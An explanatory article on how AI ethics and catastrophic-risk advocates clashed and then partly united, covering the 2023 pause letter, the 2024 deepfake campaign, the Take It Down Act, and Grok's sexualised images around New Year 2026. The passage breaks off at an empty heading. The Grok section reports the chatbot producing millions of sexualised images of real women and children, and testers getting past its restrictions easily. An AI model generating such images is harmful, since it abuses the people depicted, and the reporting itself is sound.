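# AI incidents that united ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates

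## The two groups of AI critics and why they quarrelled

Ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates had long treated each other as rivals, but several events between 2024 and 2026 put them on the same side. The main cases are sexual deepfakes (AI-made images, videos or voice recordings that pass for a real person), the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, attempts in Washington to override US states' AI laws, and break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Ethics advocates work on harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, exploitation, loss of privacy and abuse. Catastrophic-risk advocates worry mainly that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The two groups have been hostile to each other even though both want governments to regulate the companies that build AI.

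AI ethics research grew out of work on biased algorithms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system does harm, these researchers tend to look for the cause in the institutions behind it and in old inequalities that the technology repeats at scale. Two of their best-known organisations are the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed typical concerns: wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. The usual remedies are audits, disclosure, a say for the people a system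 affects, and someone a court can hold responsible.

Catastrophic-risk advocates draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody could then stop it. Researchers who took up this worry call their field AI safety. Much of their work is technical, including giving a system the intended goals (alignment), containing a system that has other goals (control), and working out what happens inside a system (interpretability). Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, has shaped the field's priorities. The field's most visible public advocates are the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. In politics, catastrophic-risk advocates tend to ask for limits and checks on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose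 models at a given time.

The quarrel stems from a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, people in AI safety generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents beyond anyone's control, while people in AI ethics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. People who accept the danger may see work on biased hiring software as pointless in the face of catastrophe, while those who reject it will see AI safety funding as money taken from people already being harmed. Reserving the word "safety" for extinction also gives offence, because it implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it singles out. Political differences add to the strain. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, observe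 that the labour, racial and environmental concerns of AI ethics echo those of the American left, while many on the other side are closer to techno-libertarians or national-security hawks. Bristow and colleagues rightly call the picture of two camps a caricature, since many people hold views from both, but in 2023 people argued as if it were accurate.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 31,000 people, including Elon Musk, eventually signed it. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. Laboratories and independent experts would use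 the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks that distinguish synthetic media from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute wanted neither a halt to AI research in general nor a ban on systems already on the market. This was meant to reassure, but to an AI ethics researcher it conceded the main point, because the systems already on the market were the ones doing the harm.

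The letter's first reference was to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Mitchell and her co-authors did not welcome the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell, by then chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, complained that the institute was taking questionable ideas for granted and pushing priorities that suited its own supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation's funding of the institute added to the tension. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other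 listed donor.

On 31 March the four authors replied through DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They attributed the harm to the actions of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The harms they described, according to long extracts in PC Gamer, included underpaid workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories produce. They argued that the race to build larger models was a series of decisions made for profit, and that people could decide otherwise.

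Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four authors as agreeing with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, some of which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. The two sides had written down overlapping demands within ten days of each other, but they did not campaign together. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued similarly in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the long-term impact of AI deserves thought, but that a pause is a feel-good measure that distracts from harder policies such as taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

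The quarrel hardened in May. Sixteen women and nonbinary experts in digital justice and human rights, including Gebru, objected to the coverage of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google and begun to warn of an existential threat. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) sets out their complaint that reporters turned to wealthy white men to explain dangers that other people had been describing for years. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023), including the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement self-serving hype that drew the public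 and regulators away from concrete harms.

Some people did not take sides. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future hazards. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the statement against AI harms that Nelson was sharing, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

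### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Baker's accusation is an empirical claim, though people on both sides have usually just asserted or denied it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that talk of existential risk has effects, such as more hype and investment, that draw attention away from present harms. They doubt each step. Hype did grow in 2023, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused it and that the boom then led to the fear of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in investment, it would not follow that anybody neglected present harms as a result.

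Häggström (2024), whose sympathies are with AI safety, examines the quarrel in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He identifies a hidden assumption that attention to the dangers of AI is fixed, so that whatever one group gains the other must lose. But alarm about extinction may increase the total, and some of the increase may go to discrimination or labour conditions. The early evidence he reviews leans this way, since AI ethics seems to have gained attention and resources in the months after the pause letter, though too much else happened in 2023 to say why. He also finds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics advocates.

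*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test so far of the distraction charge, a set of three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the charge holds for individual readers, people who have just read about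 extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

| Effect of reading extinction headlines on the rating of | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
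| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their significance tests for the number of hypotheses they tested. The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of extinction and mostly no less worried about anything else. The one result that favours the critics is a 0.42-point drop in May in the rated impact of immediate harms. It just misses the usual significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.051) and disappeared in June in a larger sample, so it is probably noise. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

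The experiments tested individuals, but the critics were talking about regulators, funders and editors, who work with limited budgets and limited space. Five headlines in an online survey cannot show how a ministry sets its agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving the question open for institutions. No comparable test of institutions has settled the matter, and critics have continued to make the charge. Lennard (2026) repeated it in The Intercept on 14 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The same day, Futrelle (2026) argued the opposite in another left-wing magazine, The Nation, telling readers in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* to be afraid and to regulate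 aggressively. In an October interview with Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru still called claims of existential risk overblown and saw them as a way for companies to capture their regulators.

### How wide the divide is among researchers

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and picked out those on AI safety or AI ethics, first by keyword and then with a language model. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They used keywords to label 2,874 of the papers as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics, and 609 as both. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

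Of these ties, 83.1% joined authors from the same group. The share was 73.5% among ties that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% among those that involved an ethics researcher. The total is higher than either share because a tie between the groups lowers both groups' shares but enters the total only once. The three figures fit together exactly if the calculation includes only two kinds of author. But Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects, so they must have either left these people out of the 83.1% figure or assigned each of them to one group. There is a real gap between specialists, since after five steps from co-author to co-author only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. Still, "over 80% of collaborations" makes the field sound more divided than it is.

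AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade 3,536 papers on how far each engages with the other field, and checked a subset by hand. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and found only 32 that were written to discredit the other side. These made up 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers, which supports Häggström's impression that the hostility comes mainly from the ethics side. The public fight of 2023 involved a small number of prominent people.

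### Who counts as an ethics advocate, and what counts as uniting

These measurements cover only academics, who are just part of the ethics side. The term "ethics advocates" covers two groups with few members or habits in common. AI ethics researchers, such as Gebru, Bender and Mitchell, study the technology itself and have a long-standing dispute with AI safety. Child-safety, women's, consumer and civil-liberties groups mostly existed before the current AI boom, and took up AI because it had begun to hurt the people they already represented. The two sometimes act together, as when Gebru and Jessica González of Free Press, a media-rights group, both signed the May 2023 letter. But an organisation of bereaved parents has no stake in an argument about Bostrom, and can work with the Future of Life Institute without retracting earlier criticism. These advocacy groups also disagree among themselves,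 since a civil-liberties group may regard a law that a child-safety group wants as censorship. In the cases from 2024 to 2026, much depends on which of these groups joined.

How people framed an event also mattered. A frame is a description of what went wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. After the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute argued that laboratories caught in a race had built something nobody could reliably control, and that they should stop. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors argued that companies had marketed a product that exploited workers and took other people's data, and that the law should hold them to account. The two frames differ most over blame. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises work by Johnson and Verdicchio, who warn that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the humans who direct them. The "Stochastic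 Parrots" authors made a similar objection to the institute's letter. Campaigners can also choose a frame for its effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) advises those who fear catastrophe to talk about nearer harms, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death.

An incident unites the two sides only if at least one group from each signs, sponsors or testifies for the same demand. Groups that do this form a coalition, whether or not they share reasons. Separate expressions of alarm about the same event do not count, and neither do policies that both sides could support but have not demanded together. In August 2024, Arnold and Toner listed policies that each side could support for its own purposes, including independent audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability, but they still saw the feud preventing a united front. The pause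 letter does not count either, because the people it cited refused to support it. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, did meet the standard in October 2023, when they published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both current and future harms of AI.

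## The 2024 campaign against deepfakes

Both sides accepted that sexual deepfakes did harm, and AI ethics researchers had already complained about them in 2023. Catastrophic-risk groups took up the subject too in early 2024, after a series of incidents made it a national issue in the United States.

Several of the incidents happened in schools. In October 2023, tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey told administrators that boys in their class had used AI to make sexually explicit images of them and were sharing the pictures. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) reports that boys in several states were using "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a convincing nude. Schools had no standard response. Francesca Mani, one of the Westfield girls, said that the school summoned the girls by reading their names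 over the intercom. Near Seattle, an assistant principal asked a detective what she was supposed to have reported. The Beverly Hills school board approved the expulsion of five students within weeks.

Mani and her mother, Dorota, began lobbying for new laws. At the time, some states treated non-consensual deepfake pornography as a crime, while California and Illinois only let victims sue, according to *AI-generated nude images of teen girls spur families to push for protections* (Hadero, 2023). Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told Hadero that the best fix would be a federal law that also penalised organisations profiting from apps that make deepfakes easy to create. Victims' advocates therefore already wanted companies held responsible, not only the boys who used their apps.

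In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. People viewed one 47 million times on X before the platform suspended the account that posted it (The Star, *Deepfake porn image of Taylor Swift on X viewed 47 million times*, 2024). The White House press secretary called the images alarming, and the White House wanted Congress to consider legislation (Sink, *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift*, 2024). Senators led by Dick Durbin introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue.

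404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* linked the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel whose members were using Designer, Microsoft's image generator. Microsoft was able to make the abuse harder, but it added protections to Designer only after journalists had described the problem. In the same month, a fake recording of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary, which made deepfakes an election issue as well.

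### The letter of February 2024

On 21 February 2024, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has written about existential risk, released an open letter titled *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. The letter defines deepfakes as AI-made voices, images or videos that are "non-consensual or grossly misleading" and that a reasonable person would take for real. The definition excludes slight alterations, and entertainment and satire that are easy to recognise as synthetic. It suits fraud and election deception better than sexual abuse, because a fake nude labelled as fake does not deceive anyone but still humiliates the person it shows.

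The signatories asked governments to fully criminalise deepfake child pornography, even if the children in it are fictional, and to set criminal penalties for anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or knowingly helps them spread. They also wanted a legal duty on those who develop or distribute audio and visual software to stop it from producing harmful deepfakes, with liability if the safeguards are too easy to get round.

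More than 300 people had signed the letter at its launch, and over 400 had by that morning, Tong reported for Reuters. Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) put the number above 850, and the total later reached at least 1,655. That is far fewer than the 31,000 names on the pause letter, but unlike that letter, this one was signed by a leading AI ethics researcher, Joy Buolamwini. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent computer scientists who had endorsed the pause, also signed, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute.

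Buolamwini also supplied a statement for the launch, which appears in PR Newswire's *More than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* (2024). She called for biometric rights, meaning control over the use of one's own likeness, and argued that algorithmic abuse falls hardest on already marginalised people. She wanted deepfake pornography of adults to be a crime too. Her statement uses the language of AI ethics, not that of extinction risk. Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, also demanded that "platforms and bad actors" be held to account. The press release lists none of the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors among the signatories, so Buolamwini's support is not evidence that AI ethics researchers in general had reconciled with catastrophic-risk advocates.

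The letter begins with the risks of AI in general, citing warnings by many experts that AI could do significant harm to humanity if people handle it irresponsibly. It then cites AI's ability to imitate real humans as something that greatly compounds its impact. The letter does not use the word "extinction", but a catastrophic-risk advocate could read "harm to humanity" as including it, while an ethics advocate could read the phrase as fraud and abuse on a large scale. The letter also includes a note that signers may have different reasons for signing and may not agree with all of the supporting arguments that follow, which cover sexual abuse, fraud, elections, public confusion and the livelihoods of performers.

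Ethics advocates had identified the problem years earlier, but they joined a campaign organised mostly by the catastrophic-risk side. Three weeks before the letter, ControlAI, a campaign group whose main concern is the extinction risk from advanced AI, published *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), which had the same title and much of the same wording. The Center for AI Safety helped to prepare or promote the letter, and the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI were among the groups that publicised it by email. The website that hosted it, OpenLetter.net, belongs to a company that Tallinn funds.

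The campaign used its statistics loosely. The letter cites a 400% rise in sexual deepfake content between 2022 and 2023, a figure that ControlAI's researchers took from the website Home Security Heroes. The press release changed this to a 400% rise in all deepfake creation between 2019 and 2023, a period for which the letter gives 550%. The growth was still real, as the independent researcher Genevieve Oh counted more than 143,000 new deepfake videos in 2023, more than in all previous years combined.

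### The supply-chain argument

*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a policy paper for ControlAI, makes the fullest case for developer liability. It divides the production of a deepfake into steps. A model developer trains an AI model that can generate images, voices or video. A model provider, often the same company, makes it available to users. Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out the machines on which others train and run models. Finally, a user types in a request or uploads a classmate's photograph. There are few companies at the start of this chain and potentially billions of people at the end, so a law that punishes only users has to catch many offenders one by one, usually after the damage is done.

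Miotti and Wasil therefore want duties at every step. Creating and spreading deepfakes would be a crime, and victims could sue. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes, that users could not easily bypass these measures, and that the training data contained no illegal material. Researchers had recently found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image models, and its makers voluntarily withdrew it. Model and compute providers would have to monitor use and cut off abusers, much as banks must identify their customers and report suspected money laundering.

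More than 30 girls in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that they appeared in sexual deepfakes, and the state had no law that specifically penalised making or sharing such images. A criminal law would have helped only if somebody identified the boys. The supply-chain proposal would already have required the company behind the tool to make the images hard to produce, and would have let the girls sue the company if it had been negligent.

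The main difficulty is software that people have already downloaded, which Miotti and Wasil acknowledge nobody can withdraw. DeepFaceLab, a free tool for swapping faces, runs on the user's own computer, where its makers cannot see what anyone does with it. Miotti and Wasil still expect their law to limit malicious users to interfaces that a company controls, which is too optimistic, since old tools would go on working. Under the proposal, developers could no longer safely publish a capable new image generator for anyone to download. Many programmers would see this as a serious drawback, but it would appeal to people who fear that a future model could help to kill millions, because no one could recall that model after its release either.

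Victims' groups had different reasons to like developer liability. Many of the people who make deepfakes are minors, and many stay anonymous, whereas a company can be found and can pay damages. The supply-chain argument also blamed the companies behind the technology, as "Stochastic Parrots" had, and people could accept it without believing that a machine might act on its own.

Catastrophic-risk advocates also saw the argument as a precedent, because it would hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for what strangers do with it and require evidence that the safeguards work. Miotti and Wasil describe deepfakes as one of the first clear cases in which rapid gains in AI capability threaten society as a whole, and hope the response will leave protections in place against later threats. They refer readers to their earlier proposals on extinction risk and on a worldwide cap on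 computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action*, a set of recommendations on the US Senate's AI plans, applies similar reasoning to advanced general-purpose AI and would require developers to prove that a system is suitable for release.

The two sides did not value this part of the programme equally. Neither Buolamwini nor Gardner mentioned model developers in their statements for the letter. Franks wanted to penalise businesses that profit from deepfake apps, which is a narrower aim than making OpenAI or Google liable for an image generator with thousands of innocent uses. This difference became important only when Congress had to choose what to enact.

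### The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes

The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI also built a standing coalition, the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which the Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* says began in February 2024. Its members included the National Organization for Women, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the women's rights group Equality Now, the children's charity Plan International and Encode Justice. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* describes the coalition as "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere" and presents this as an achievement. The campaign clearly united catastrophic-risk advocates with women's and children's groups behind a shared demand. It did much less to unite them with AI ethics researchers, who are hard to find in its published member lists.

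Relations between ethics advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates also improved in at least one other case. Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* lists the Future of Life Institute among the signatories of a letter about deepfakes and democracy. Free Press also signed the letter, although it had published the May 2023 complaint about the coverage of Geoffrey Hinton.

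In Britain, ControlAI offered legislators a draft bill and a draft amendment that they could attach to other legislation. Publicly, 64 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies endorsed a ban across the supply chain. In Washington, the Future of Life Institute tried to extend bills drafted by others to cover developers. Its *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) goes through the main bills and proposes new wording. For a House bill on intimate images, the institute suggested a private right of action, which would let injured people sue any developer or provider that intentionally or negligently failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the abuse.

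Another House bill, the NO AI FRAUD Act, already covered companies that offer cloning software, but only if the software's primary purpose was to make replicas of particular people. The institute wanted to cover any tool that could make such replicas "without extraordinary effort". That change would have extended the bill from specialised apps to general-purpose models, which worried the institute more. The institute also wanted damages of $50,000 for each injured person instead of for each violation, since releasing a tool might count as a single violation even if it hurt many people.

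The campaign kept recruiting through the summer. *Artist Rights Alliance, Annie Lennox Speak Out with Ban Deepfakes Campaign* (Cumming, 2024) announced that the singer and the musicians' organisation had joined, and Lennox called for holding AI companies accountable. Two House members, the Republican Jake LaTurner and the Democrat Joe Morelle, then said that developers of deepfake systems should be liable. *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024) reports their remarks alongside polls in which 70% to 84% of respondents favoured legal liability for AI companies. The poll questions were about political fakes and scams, so the results show support for the principle of liability but do not measure opinion on sexual images.

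ControlAI had already ended its campaign, which it dates from December 2023 to June 2024, before either of the main federal bills passed a chamber of Congress. Its later work focused on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute and the women's groups continued without it. ControlAI's early exit fits the suspicion that some catastrophic-risk advocates saw deepfakes mainly as a way to establish rules for AI developers. But coalition members do not need to share a motive, and ControlAI had never hidden its concern with extinction.

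### From two federal bills to one law

The last push of 2024 had different leaders and a smaller demand. On 5 December, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies on emerging technology, wrote to the leaders of the House of Representatives. They asked the House to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate had approved in July, and the Take It Down Act, which the Senate had approved that week. More than 30 organisations supported the letter. They included the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, the child-safety group Common Sense Media, the consumer group Public Citizen, the conservative American Principles Project, and the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies (Encode, 2024).

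Whether this second coalition joined the two sides depends on how one classifies its leaders. Encode had ties to both, since it began with algorithmic bias and spent part of 2024 sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation presented itself as a public-interest technology group. In MacKenzie's *Coalition Pushes Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*, its president, Brad Carson, compared the moment with Congress's failure to regulate social media in time and did not mention catastrophe. The December letter is better evidence that groups with an interest in frontier AI could work with victims' organisations than that people who feared extinction had allied with AI ethics advocates.

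Neither bill contained the third demand of the February letter. The DEFIANCE Act would have allowed lawsuits against people who make or share the images, but the Future of Life Institute had warned in May that it gave developers no incentive to change their models. The House passed neither bill before the session ended. The next Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Act makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent. Threatening to distribute deepfakes can also lead to prison. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing images within 48 hours of a valid report.

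| Measure | People who make or share the images | Platforms | Developers of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 letter | Criminal penalties | Criminal penalties for knowingly helping the spread | Duty to prevent harmful deepfakes, with liability for weak safeguards |
| DEFIANCE Act | Victims can sue | No removal duty | No duty to prevent deepfakes |
| Take It Down Act | Publication is a crime | Removal within 48 hours of a valid report | No duty to prevent deepfakes |

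Developer liability did not make it into the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The removal duty falls on "covered platforms", which WSGR Data Advisor's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025) describes as services whose main business is a public forum for user content. A company that only trains an image model is outside that definition, and the criminal provisions cover publishing images, not supplying the tools to make them. A business that owns both a generator and a forum has duties because of the forum. This became important when Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced sexualised images of real people and revived interest in the DEFIANCE Act.

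The industry's position may help explain the omission. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critical legal analysis, notes overwhelming support for the law among technology companies. Those companies had little reason to support a bill that let victims sue the makers of general-purpose models, and the December coalition would probably have lost its industry member by asking for one. Dropping the demand made a law easier to pass but removed the provision that catastrophic-risk groups had most wanted.

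Later proposals also sought to hold the makers of AI tools responsible. In February 2026 the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* (2026) announced plans to criminalise those who design and supply nudification tools. This was closer to what Franks had asked for than to ControlAI's proposal, because it singled out tools for a particular abuse. In the United States, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state bill drafted for the Future of Life Institute, applied an argument first made about fake images of schoolgirls to the most capable AI systems. The bill treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would allow joint and several liability across the AI value chain, so an injured person could recover the full damages from any responsible company in it.

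### Civil-liberties objections

In December 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, were already urging lawmakers to avoid deepfake bills that would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A lawyer for the ACLU's New Jersey branch pointed out that existing laws on cyber harassment could deal with some of the abuse.

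One of their objections challenges the core of the supply-chain argument. Writing about other bills, EFF argued that a company that merely provides a tool for expression should not be liable for what people do with it, just as nobody blames Adobe for a deceptive picture made in Photoshop. In its comments on the DEFIANCE Act, the Future of Life Institute answered that AI differs from traditional editing software because it makes realistic fakes trivial to produce in large numbers. This is a good reason to expect more from the developer of an image generator than from Adobe, but it does not settle how much more, or how a court should decide when a safeguard is too easy to circumvent.

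Miotti and Wasil reply to the free-speech objection by pointing to copyright and defamation, two areas where American law restricts speech but allows parody, criticism and news. They propose similar exceptions for harmless imitation. But the speaker won in two of the Supreme Court cases they cite, *New York Times v. Sullivan* and *Hustler v. Falwell*. The cases show that courts can draw such lines, but offer little assurance that a broad ban on deepfakes would survive. The objection is much weaker against a ban on publishing fake nudes of real people than against the letter's wider category of "grossly misleading" media, which could include political speech.

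Critics of the Take It Down Act focus on its removal process. According to the American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Addressing Free Speech and Privacy Concerns*, the process has few safeguards, and a broad reading of the criminal section could make platforms criminally liable for what their users post. The think tank suggests adding a sentence to the law that excludes platforms from that section. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* warns that the removal duty may apply to more than the images the criminal ban covers. A site that has two days to judge a complaint and faces penalties for leaving an image up will be tempted to delete lawful material.

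Supporters can answer that the duty begins only with a valid report, and that delay causes much of the harm. Miotti and Wasil observe that people may share a deepfake hundreds of thousands of times before a platform detects it. But a wrongful removal also does most of its damage in the first days, for example when the material concerns an election, so this point supports the critics' case for better safeguards against false reports as much as it supports fast removal.

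The critics also distrust the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal duty. Nelson Mullins (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Act extends the commission's authority to non-profit organisations, which it usually cannot regulate. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was keen to enforce the law together with the Department of Homeland Security, and raises the concern that the administration will use it against speech it dislikes. Clearer definitions would limit the opportunities for this, but a victims' group that wants images removed quickly and a civil-liberties group that distrusts the government in power would still disagree about how much power to give the commission.

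## Grok's sexualised images, 2025 to 2026

Around New Year 2026, X filled with sexualised pictures of women and children that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. It was the largest such case so far, and it came more than four months before the May 2026 deadline for platforms to comply with the Take It Down Act's removal duty. The campaigners of 2024 had described a supply chain of separate companies, but in this case xAI trained the model, offered it to the public and owned the network on which the pictures spread.

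People were asking Grok's account on X to undress women as early as June or July 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), and in August xAI launched a "spicy" mode that could produce pornographic images and videos. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) explains that the image generator was then a separate app with some obstacles to using photographs of real people. By late December those obstacles were gone, and anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph, tell Grok to "put her in a bikini", and see the result posted publicly.

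Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 8 January X limited the account's image generation to paying users, which critics described as charging for abuse. A week later X announced that nobody could prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Common Sense Media's testers could still get revealing deepfakes from a free account without sophisticated tricks. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website.

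### How many images

The figure campaigners quote most is about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the result. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, which scales up to 3,002,712. It also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives the estimate of about 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone.

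The center's definition of a sexual image matters more than the sampling error. It counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The person did not have to be real or have objected, so Musk's picture of himself would count. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, later wrote of "3 million sexual deepfakes", a stronger claim than the center's findings supported.

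Other counts support the scale, if not the exact number. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined a separate collection of more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's output would exceed that even if most of the 1.8 million images were harmless.

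### Who signed the three joint demands

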